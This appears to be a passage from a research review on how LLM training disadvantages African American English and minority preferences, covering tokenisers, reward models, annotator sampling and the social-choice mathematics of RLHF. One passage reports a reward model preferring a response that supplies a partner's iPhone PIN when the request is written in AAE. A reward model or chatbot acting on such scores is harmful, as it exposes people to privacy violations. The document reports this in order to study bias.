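A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, tends to split text in a scarce dialect into more of them. Elle compared seven tokenisers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's, on Groenwold and colleagues' Twitter pairs. The AAE tweets needed about seven more tokens per 100 words than their counterparts. A company that charges by the token therefore charges AAE speakers slightly more for the same message. The gap seemed to shrink a little in newer tokenisers, but the trend was not statistically significant.

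Token counts are a poor guide to how well a model works in a dialect. Elle found that text converted by rule into AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English needed more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer, perhaps because the conversion rules for those two drop small words. Yet Pan and colleagues found the largest accuracy losses in Singaporean English. Elle also notes that the ranking by token count loosely follows the average incomes of each dialect's speakers, but with only five dialects that could easily be a coincidence.

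To test whether tokenisation causes the accuracy gap, Elle gave nine small open models questions from ReDial split into single characters. A model's vocabulary includes single characters, so this doesn't require retraining. If the gap came from the way the tokeniser splits AAE words, it should have shrunk with this change. Instead it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The models were also more uncertain about the next token in the AAE version of 93% of the pairs, with either tokenisation.

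The experiment rules out switching tokenisers after training as an easy remedy. The tokeniser may still be a cause, because all nine models had learned from ordinary tokens, and any harm from those tokens during pre-training was already in the weights. Testing for that would require training one model on characters from the start and another on ordinary tokens, using the same text.

### What a model learns from each dialect

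Elle measured the pre-training penalty for poor predictions on ReDial, using nine base models. Every model had a higher penalty for AAE than for SAE, by 0.56 on average. Because the penalty is a logarithm, this gap means that the models typically gave the right token a probability about 43% lower in AAE, for example about 0.11 instead of 0.20. Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern in rule-generated text, using a model trained on the web collection FineWeb.

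Elle also examined how each text would change a model. To reduce the penalty, the training program calculates which way and how far to move each weight, and the full list of these adjustments is called the gradient. Two texts that teach a model the same thing should have similar gradients, so one might expect the SAE and AAE versions of a question to move the weights in much the same direction. Elle compressed each gradient from billions of numbers to 8,192 and measured the similarity between pairs on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

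The two versions of a question had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two different questions in SAE. Elle concludes that changing the dialect disturbs training more than changing the subject does. As a control, Elle damaged the SAE questions in several ways and compared each damaged version with its original. The last column of the table gives the typical perplexity ratio, which measures how much harder each token of the new text was to predict than in the original. A ratio of 1 means it was no harder.

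| Compared with an SAE question | Gradient similarity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A different SAE question | 0.57 | – |
| 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Random characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| **The AAE version** | **0.35** | **1.65** |
| Random capital letters | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Alternating capital letters | 0.29 | 0.92 |

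The controls suggest that the measure responds mostly to spelling and style. Writing a question in alternating capitals keeps every word the same and doesn't make the tokens harder to predict, yet it changed the gradient more than AAE did. Different SAE questions score well on the measure because they share spelling and style, and in Elle's version of ReDial they also share a multiple-choice format. The gradients show that a model would not learn the same thing from the AAE and SAE versions of a question, but they don't show that AAE is unusually hard to learn, especially since all nine models had finished pre-training and had already seen far more SAE.

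The accuracy results are more worrying. Elle gave nine instruction-trained models the AAE questions, the damaged SAE questions and machine translations into six languages, including Khmer and Yoruba. AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, and the other changes lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Dropping 15% of the characters made the text harder to predict than AAE did but lowered accuracy far less. So unpredictable wording can't fully explain the drop, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' experiment with typos.

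Elle's controls don't include free rewrites in plain SAE, so some of the 3.09 points could come from rephrasing alone. The problem isn't limited to small models, since GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in SAE and 88.0% in AAE even when it reasoned step by step.

### Reward models

A reward model could narrow or widen the gap that pre-training leaves. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They converted 1,843 prompts and their responses into AAE, using ten grammar rules from VALUE and ten rules for spelling words the way AAE speakers pronounce them. Then they counted how often each model scored the better response higher. Accuracy was four percentage points lower in AAE on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models.

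Some of these errors concerned safety. When a prompt asked in SAE for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to a response that supplied a number. A chatbot trained on such scores might be less careful with AAE speakers. But this is one example the researchers chose, and the average drop is a better measure of the problem.

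Mire and colleagues also found that the reward models steer conversations towards SAE. After an AAE prompt, all 17 gave higher scores to SAE responses than to the same responses in AAE, and the gap was similar after SAE prompts. Many AAE speakers may not mind, given the evidence that some prefer chatbots that reply in SAE. But a user who asks for a reply in AAE could have trouble getting one.

The preference for SAE is much less clear in human-written text. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, six of the reward models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two had no significant preference. The test isn't ideal because these texts had no prompts, which reward models normally need. In the converted text, some of the low scores for AAE responses may reflect awkward writing, since AAE-speaking students in earlier checks rated respelled social media posts only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

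Elle's test of ten reward models used the speaker-written questions from ReDial. Each reward model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE question and once after the AAE question. On average, answers to coding questions scored higher after the SAE version, answers to logic and planning questions scored higher after the AAE version, and scores for answers to maths questions did not differ significantly. All the effects were small.

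Elle also had the reward models score single words as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than words found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate". This is probably weak evidence about dialect, since "Calculate" is a strange answer in any variety of English.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the responses, while Elle changed only the dialect of the question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model's preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose two responses score 2.0 and 1.0 after an SAE question, and 1.6 and 0.6 after the AAE version. Both scores fall by 0.4, but the difference is still 1.0, so the preference for the first response is equally strong. In principle,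 training would therefore have the same effect in both dialects. Elle's method would record a bias of 0.4 here, while Mire and colleagues' accuracy test would correctly record none.

For that reason, the four-point drop in accuracy is the more useful finding for developers, even though it depends on converted text. Both studies support the claim that reward models respond to dialect when the meaning stays the same, and neither found that they consistently correct the gap from pre-training. But neither study trained a language model on the reward models' scores, so it is unknown how much of the problem would reach a chatbot's users.

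Part of a reward model's behaviour is set before it is trained on any human feedback. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which Elle also co-wrote, compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

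To test whether the starting model caused the difference in values, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but did not close the gap between either model and Qwen, a Chinese model that favoured relationships more than Gemma did.

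Christian and colleagues studied values, mostly through one-word answers, and did not test dialect. Their result still matters for anyone who hopes to represent people through feedback alone. In the nursing-home example, the reward model might favour family duty or independence before any annotator has compared responses. If a developer has only a few thousand comparisons from a minority group, the choice of starting model may influence the reward model more than the group does.

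### Which stage causes the gap

The evidence doesn't establish Elle's conclusion that the disadvantage enters at every stage of training. If AAE is scarce in the training text, that alone could lead to extra tokens, higher penalties in pre-training and less reliable reward scores, so the differences at four stages might have a single cause. Elle trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments therefore can't identify when the disparities arise.

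British English is a useful comparison because it is less common online than American English but still prestigious. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tracked 1,813 pairs of British and American words and spellings through training. American forms were more common in all six collections of pre-training text and in all 21 of the datasets they examined from later stages, which included preference comparisons. Tokenisers generally split American forms into fewer pieces. Ten models also gave British forms lower probabilities, even when both forms had the same number of tokens. Being less common, without being stigmatised, therefore seems enough to produce much of the pattern that Elle found for AAE. It would not explain why models call AAE speakers lazy, which more likely comes from contempt in the training text.

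Finding the cause would take experiments that change only one thing at a time, like the one by Christian and colleagues. A developer could train two small models on the same web text, filtered with a blocklist for only one of them, and test both on the same speaker-written pairs. Repeating this with different tokenisers and preference data would show how much each stage contributes. Small models would be cheaper to train, though the results might not carry over to large ones.

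### Remedies and what they cost

Dodge and colleagues recommend abandoning blocklists. This would restore some AAE but also much obscene text, and Deas and colleagues' annotators found more inappropriate and stereotyped writing in the version of C4 without the blocklist. Replacing the list with a toxicity classifier may not help, since toxicity classifiers were among the filters that gave AAE lower scores. Developers can at least test a filter before using it by running it on interviews with AAE speakers and similar interviews with SAE speakers, then comparing how much it removes from each.

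Studies differ on whether looser filters make a model worse overall. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that they need not. It removed filters one at a time from a standard cleaning process, including a filter for English that had kept only 28.2% of the data, and concluded that pre-training is "surprisingly resilient". *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that for German, which has far less text available, training several times on a small, strictly filtered set gave better results than training once on a larger, less filtered one.

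Standard test questions contain almost no dialect, so they can't show which approach is better for dialect speakers. A strict German filter could raise a model's average score while making the model worse for someone who writes in Bavarian. Any comparison of filters should therefore include a dialect test.

Since AAE is scarce even before filtering, developers could look elsewhere for more text from its speakers. Transcribed interviews are the most natural source, but there are not many. The transcripts that Deas and colleagues used, from a research collection called CORAAL, total less than a million words, while C4 has about 156 billion tokens. Adding them would barely change the make-up of a pre-training collection, but they could be enough for testing filters or for a short period of extra training.

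Taking more text from social media would be easier, but it raises the question of consent. Someone who agreed to talk to a linguist, or who posted a joke for friends, did not agree to help build a commercial chatbot. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting AAE without its speakers' consent and involvement could expose private information and spread false ideas of the dialect. Mire and colleagues add the risks of surveillance and of companies profiting from a culture they don't understand, and they want AAE speakers to have real power over these decisions. Gururangan and colleagues did not ask the student journalists for permission, so they used the articles only to test the filter and didn't release them. Withholding text offers less protection when it is used for training, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data.

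Developers could train a model on existing SAE text that a program such as Multi-VALUE has converted to AAE. This avoids collecting anyone's private writing and pairs each converted sentence with its original. But the model could learn the program's rules and still misread real speakers. It might also start to write the program's unnatural AAE, so converted text is safer in the user's half of a training example than in the model's reply. Kondapally and colleagues tried to equalise ratings of matched tweets, but the improvement didn't reliably extend to side-by-side comparisons, which is another reason for caution. Developers should judge this method only on speaker-written text that the model has not seen.

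Developers can adapt a model to a dialect by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original model unchanged. This takes much less computation than retraining, and the model's performance in SAE is unaffected when the adapter is off. However, it is hard to know when to turn the adapter on. Asking users to declare their dialect is intrusive, and the classifier that Deas and colleagues checked was wrong about most of the web pages to which it gave its highest confidence scores. Speakers also mix dialects within a conversation. Neither Elle nor Mire and colleagues tested adapters, and Elle's results give some reason to doubt that repairing one component would be enough, since removing the tokeniser's influence left the accuracy gap in place.

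Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the datasets used to train reward models and think this partly explains the drop in accuracy. Collecting preference comparisons on prompts written by AAE speakers would help fill that gap and provide the natural test that their study lacked. This could be expensive if dialect needs anything like the 100,000 comparisons that Christian and colleagues needed for values, although nobody has shown that it does. The results would also depend heavily on who makes the comparisons.

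The easiest remedy to set up is to have the model restate an AAE question in SAE before answering. In Lin and colleagues' tests, this recovered part of the loss but made answers longer. It also spares users from translating their own questions, which AAE speakers have described as frustrating in research that Mire and colleagues cite. But a model that misunderstands a dialect will also mistranslate it. If it turns "She BIN married" into "She was married", it will answer the wrong question, and the user may never find out why the answer was wrong. Showing users the restated question would let them correct it, but they would then be doing some of the translation themselves.

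## Deciding whose feedback to collect

A developer who wants a model to reflect more people's preferences can start by changing who compares the model's responses. Hiring a more varied group of annotators is simpler than inventing a new training method, but it only helps if the group includes enough people from each minority and their disagreements are kept in the training data.

### Who the annotators are

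Preference comparisons mostly come from people who are easy to hire. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) lists crowdworkers, tech workers and university students among the usual sources. Companies also send the work to low-wage countries, and *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) names Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines.

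Screening and instructions affect whose views are collected, as does recruitment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares how companies handled them in 2022. OpenAI filtered annotators partly by agreement. Anthropic removed only a few whose work was very poor, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. DeepMind asked annotators whether a response broke particular rules, such as one against giving financial advice. A filter based on agreement can exclude people with unusual views before they contribute any ratings. Asking about rules also leaves annotators little room to express their own preferences, since they aren't asked whether the rules are good.

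Outsiders can rarely check who the annotators were. OpenAI reported the demographics of the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and most were English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, noted that most later human preference datasets left this information out. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) searched Google's reports on its early Gemini models. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data collection, but did not say whether this includes preference comparisons or how many comparisons it had collected.

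*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found persistent secrecy across the industry about data labour, the work of the people who write and rate training data. The average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the next edition, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of that fall may be due to new indicators introduced in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

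### What PRISM made visible

Without records of who preferred what, nobody can tell whether a group's preferences differ from everyone else's. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected such records from 1,500 people in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They used Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. They recruited 300 people each in the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies and gave each world region a similar quota. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

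Participants first described themselves and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then talked with 21 models about subjects they chose. In most conversations, Kirk and colleagues encouraged them to raise something controversial or important to them. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The ranking of the models depended on who was rating them. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this could be chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Differences in what people talked about could also explain some of it, but not all, because people who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

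Kirk and colleagues also tested letting one group choose a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels from the American sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and measured how much other people liked that model. Small panels were more likely to make a poor choice, and all-male panels chose worse for the public than mixed ones. Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the public as a whole than representative panels of the same size, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred them, even though their choices left non-white people worse off.

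No model suited most people. Participants chose the most popular one at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with 25% for an even split. The models are now obsolete, but the records are still useful. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the records to study personalised models and notes that few other datasets have the necessary features.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale returned to the 1,500 descriptions of how AI should behave and found details that a preference comparison does not record. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the descriptions, and every other value came up in less than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. They disagreed openly about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety limits should be. Many distinguished between what a model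 should do by default and on request.

The low percentages don't show that most people reject these values. The answers averaged 40 words, so participants probably wrote down whatever came to mind first. When asked directly in the same survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. The disagreement over definitions is more persuasive, though two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately.

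### How many people to recruit

A representative sample can contain too few members of a small group to show what the group wants. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people will include about 20 of them. If the developer asks whether they prefer response A or B, the 95% margin of error for a sample of n people is at most:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For a sample of 20 people, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. If 60% of them choose option A, real support in the group could be anywhere from about 38% to 82%. Collecting more comparisons from the same 20 people would show more precisely what they want, but they may still be unusual for the group.

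The developer could instead recruit 300 members of the group and 700 other people, which cuts the margin for the group to about 6 points. The sample as a whole now contains far too many members of the group, so estimates for the population need weights. Each member counts as 0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 0.067 of a person, and everyone else as 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4. Unequal weights make a sample less precise, and the usual formula for its effective size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

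1,000² / (300 × 0.067² + 700 × 1.4²) ≈ 728

| | Random sample | With extra recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 20 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 700 |
| Margin of error for the group | 22 points | 6 points |
| Effective sample for the population | 1,000 | 728 |
| Margin of error for the population | 3.1 points | 3.6 points |

Knowing what the group thinks is worth losing half a point of precision about the population. Finding members of the group is the larger problem, because a recruiter contacting the public at random would have to screen about 15,000 people to find 300. These margins of error also assume random sampling within each group. People who sign up for paid surveys online may differ from those who don't, and no formula based on sample size corrects for that.

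### Choosing a panel by lottery

Developers can also correct an unbalanced dataset after collecting it. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, which often select their members by lottery (sortition). They set quotas for seven traits, including ethnicity, religion and education, to match the US adult population. A program then found panels of 145 PRISM participants that met every quota and built a lottery to choose among them. It set the odds to maximize the lowest chance of selection that any participant had, then the second lowest, and so on. This keeps people with rare combinations of traits from being left out almost every time.

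Sana and colleagues used the lottery to train two models. They trained one only on the comparisons of a single panel drawn by the lottery, and the other on everyone's comparisons, weighting each person by their chance of selection. Someone with a 40% chance therefore counted four times as much as someone with a 10% chance.

The researchers tested the models using 75 principles for AI that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the models' answers. With the largest model (8 billion weights), the panel version beat a version trained on all of PRISM in 61.8% of comparisons. The weighted version beat that same full-PRISM version in 52.0%, where 50% would mean no difference.

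The two results should have been similar, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version has the same training objective as the average of all the panels the lottery could draw. The panel version may have done better because this panel happened to suit the test. It was also trained on each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset, although it still ranked first when they shortened its training. Drawing several panels would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

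The weighted version is the better test of weighting because it uses the same comparisons as the baseline, and its advantage is small. Some of that advantage may not come from demographics, because the weighting also stopped participants who had made many comparisons from counting more than others. The panel matched US demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the US sample, so most came from elsewhere. The principles came from a vote of the general public, so a closer match to them doesn't show that any minority is better off.

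### How annotators change the model

Different annotators can produce measurably different models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. They report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so if 40% of women considered a response toxic, about 35% of men would.

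Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Women's feedback led to slightly less toxic responses than men's (by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). Feedback from liberals led to emotionally aware responses about 5 percentage points more often than feedback from conservatives, and the gap between white and Black participants was similar.

This doesn't mean that Black participants' feedback made the models worse. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge which responses were emotionally aware, and compared its judgments with those of two experts on only 50 responses. Black participants had been more likely than white participants to call the original responses emotionally aware, so they may have a different idea of what emotional awareness involves. A model trained on their feedback could suit them well and still get a low score from GPT-4o-mini.

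Annotators might influence a model's style as well as its values. Chooi compared Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released a year later. Between the two releases, the contractor Scale AI closed its annotation platform in Nigeria. Chooi measured how closely each model's word pairs matched collections of Nigerian and American writing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base models of both generations were closer to the Nigerian collection than to the American one by 0.0149. After training with feedback, this difference grew to 0.0182 for Llama 2 and shrank to 0.0133 for Llama 3.1. Llama 2 also favoured "it is" over "it's", which fits the formal style of much Nigerian English.

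This is weak evidence that Nigerian annotators caused the difference. Meta probably used Scale AI, and Chooi infers from this that Nigerian annotators worked on Llama 2. Meta probably also changed much else in the year between the two models. The shifts are tiny, and both trained models were further from Nigerian writing than their base models, so Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English only in comparison with American English. A popular theory is that Nigerian annotators are the reason chatbots use the word "delve" so often, but Llama 3.1 used it more than Llama 2 did, and both counts were too small to be conclusive.

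Ryan and colleagues studied how the whole process of turning a base model into a chatbot affects different groups of users. They gave models transcripts of American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English playing a guessing game and asked the models for the secret word. Before chatbot training, accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between the three varieties. Afterwards, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. In one case, accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian.

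Most of the gap appeared during training on examples of good answers, before the preference comparisons, so the comparisons were not the main cause. Three of the four chatbots also learned from GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. The base models got only 5% to 8% of the words in the game right, too few to show much of a gap, so chatbot training may have revealed a difference that was already there.

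The same training moved the models' survey answers towards American opinion and away from opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before the training, and 3.5 points closer to Americans' after it. Of the four chatbots, only Llama 2 was trained on human preferences, and if Chooi is right, Nigerians supplied some of them. Hiring people from a country may therefore do little to bring a model closer to that country's opinions, perhaps because paid annotators follow the company's instructions.

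Feedback may also have no effect on subjects that the prompts leave out. Ryan and colleagues tested Starling, a reward model, on 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.85 or more with Americans' views in a Gallup poll. The chatbot trained on its scores did not pick up that ranking, probably because its training prompts rarely raised the subject. A developer who recruits a minority group should therefore let its members write prompts as well as judge responses.

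### What quotas miss

Quotas work best when members of a group want similar things, but they often don't. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A panel with the right number of conservatives could still have the wrong mix of conservative opinions, especially if that number is small.

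Quotas for one trait at a time can also miss combinations of traits. A panel could include the right share of Black people and the right share of people over 60 but no Black people over 60. The lottery that Sana and colleagues used makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also describe quotas as "imperfect proxies for values".

A demographic survey may omit the trait that matters. PRISM's demographic questions cover ethnicity and fluency in English but not dialect. Since not all African Americans speak AAE, a quota for Black participants can't guarantee feedback from people who do. A developer concerned about dialect should therefore recruit by dialect. For a disputed question, such as whether to move a parent into a nursing home, it would make sense to first ask potential annotators for their views on family duty, then check that the panel includes the main ones.

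### Settling disagreement before training

Even a well-chosen panel loses much of its value if the developer treats disagreement as error. Developers commonly collect several ratings of each response and keep only the majority's. Suppose 20% of annotators always prefer response B, everyone else prefers A, and three random annotators judge each pair. B wins only when at least two of the three come from the minority, which happens 10.4% of the time. With five annotators per pair, it happens 5.8% of the time, so adding annotators makes the minority's preference less visible. With three annotators per pair, the preference of a group that makes up 2% of annotators would win about one time in 850.

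Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement by measuring how much each reduced toxicity.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority vote, but it also supplied more training data. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority vote because both leave one rating per response, and averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Each response had only about three raters choosing among five options, so often no option had a majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why majority vote did barely better than using a single person's rating.

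They also found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity more than two-choice ratings of agree or disagree (0.242 against 0.198). They made the two-choice ratings by merging the five-point ones and dropping neutral answers, so people given only two choices might have answered differently. Both experiments measure toxicity, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent minorities better.

Some disagreement between annotators is error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having an opinion or interpret the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Developers could ask annotators some questions twice, since someone who gives the same unusual answer both times probably means it. Filtering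 annotators by how much they agree with others can't distinguish sincere unusual answers from errors.

More than one answer can also be acceptable to most people. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing one winner would discard an answer that most of them accepted. Chua and colleagues connect this to Malaysia's mix of cultures. For example, the country's independence can be dated to 1957 or, if Sabah and Sarawak are included, 1963. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two acceptable answers, so the result doesn't show that culture explains why people accept more than one.

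A developer who keeps every rating must still decide how the ratings should shape the model. In the sampling example, the 300 recruits have only 2% of the total weight once the developer corrects for oversampling them. The developer knows their preferences to within 6 percentage points, but if the rule for combining preferences always selects the majority's favourite, the model will never give the response they prefer when the majority prefers another.

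## What standard preference training does with disagreement

Even if a developer recruits a varied panel and keeps every comparison, including those that contradict each other, a minority's preferences can still lose influence at two steps of RLHF: fitting the reward model and training the policy.

### How a 60–40 split can become 98–2

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone prefers response A to response B is:

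P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. To find the scores, the training program calculates a penalty for each comparison, called the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(score of preferred response − score of rejected response))

The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The program adjusts the scores until the total loss is as small as possible.

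Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, the nursing-home answer that stresses family duty, and 40% prefer B, which stresses the user's own life. Scoring A far above B would fit the majority's choices but incur large penalties on the minority's. The total penalty is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring A equals the observed 60%, so the gap between the scores still reflects how divided the annotators were. Here the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

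The policy may not preserve that division. The tilt strength measures how weak the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is, so a penalty with a weight of 0.1 corresponds to a tilt strength of 10. If training works perfectly, Halpern and colleagues explain, each response's new probability is proportional to:

starting probability × e^(tilt strength × score)

In this example, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 once for each unit of tilt strength.

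| Tilt strength | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share, starting from 50% | A's share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98% | 86% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training at strength 1 leads it to give the 40% minority's preferred answer 40% of the time. At strength 10, the same feedback reduces that to 2%. A developer might choose the penalty only to keep the model's writing fluent, but the choice also determines how much the minority's feedback counts.

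In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of the result for strength 1. They assume that everyone's preferences depend on the same features of a response, though people can weight them differently, and that the questions used in training resemble those the model will face. Under these assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on each person as a procedure that picks a random annotator for each question and copies that annotator's choice. Stronger optimisation can lead to preference collapse, where the model concentrates on a few high-scoring responses and amplifies majority views.

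### Why broad appeal can beat a majority

With three or more responses, a single set of scores usually can't match every split. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores instead rank responses by Borda score, the share of comparisons each response wins against randomly drawn alternatives. The mathematics is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. The argument has three steps:

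1. Raising one response's score slightly changes the total loss in proportion to its predicted average win rate minus its actual average win rate.
2. At the best fit, no small change can reduce the loss, so the predicted and actual averages must be equal for every response.
3. A response's predicted average win rate rises with its score. A response that won more often on average must therefore have a higher score.

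Suppose annotators also see a compromise answer that suggests sharing the care with paid helpers. Among them, 55% rank family duty first, the compromise second and the user's own life last. The other 45% rank the compromise first, the user's own life second and family duty last. Annotators in both groups always choose according to their rankings and compare every pair equally often.

| Response | Against family duty | Against compromise | Against own life | Borda score | Fitted score |
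|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family duty | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | −0.53 |
| Compromise | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0 |
| Own life | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −1.52 |

A majority prefers family duty to each alternative, but the compromise has the highest score because it beats the third answer by a wide margin. The reward model therefore predicts that family duty beats the compromise only 37% of the time. If the policy starts with equal probabilities and the tilt strength is 10, it gives the compromise over 99% of the time and family duty about 0.5% of the time.

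Describing RLHF as majority rule is therefore accurate for two responses but can be wrong for three. Borda can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head contest, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known weakness.

Whether it is a weakness depends on what the developer wants. Everyone in the example gets their first or second choice, whereas always giving the family-duty answer would leave 45% with their last choice. But Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. A vague answer about abortion could beat every clear position on it, including a religious minority's. A response that a small group loves and most people reject does badly under both Borda and majority rule.

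Borda also rewards exaggeration. If the 55% pretended to like the compromise least, its Borda score would fall to 45%, and family duty would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. One annotator usually sees too few comparisons to have much effect, but an organised group could. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that annotators gain nothing by lying when they choose without errors and the policy chooses between two responses at strength 1. In the nursing-home example, the incentive exists because the policy gives nearly all the probability to the top-scoring response.

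### Majority-vote labels

If developers keep only the majority's judgement of each pair, the aggregation rule changes. In the nursing-home example, family duty now has a recorded win rate of 100% against both alternatives, and the compromise beats only the own-life answer, which beats neither of the others. The fitted scores rank responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule, so "majority rule" describes this version of RLHF much better.

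Majority labels also discard the size of the majority. If every label for the original pair is A, a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous preference. No finite score gap then minimises the loss, so the gap keeps growing until something else in the training process limits it.

This full effect occurs only if each label reflects the majority of the whole population. With only three random annotators per pair, the label favors A 64.8% of the time, which raises the score gap from 0.405 to 0.61. At tilt strength 5, A's share of the policy's outputs then rises from 88% to about 95%.

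### Paraphrases and unanimous choices

A response's Borda score depends on which alternatives it is compared with, even if some of them are nearly identical. Suppose now that 60% of people prefer family duty to each of the other two answers, and 75% prefer the compromise to the own-life answer. The developer then adds a paraphrase of the own-life answer that people like exactly as much as the original.

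| Response | Borda score with three responses | Borda score with the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Family duty | 60% | 60% |
| Compromise | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| Own life | 32.5% | 38.3% |

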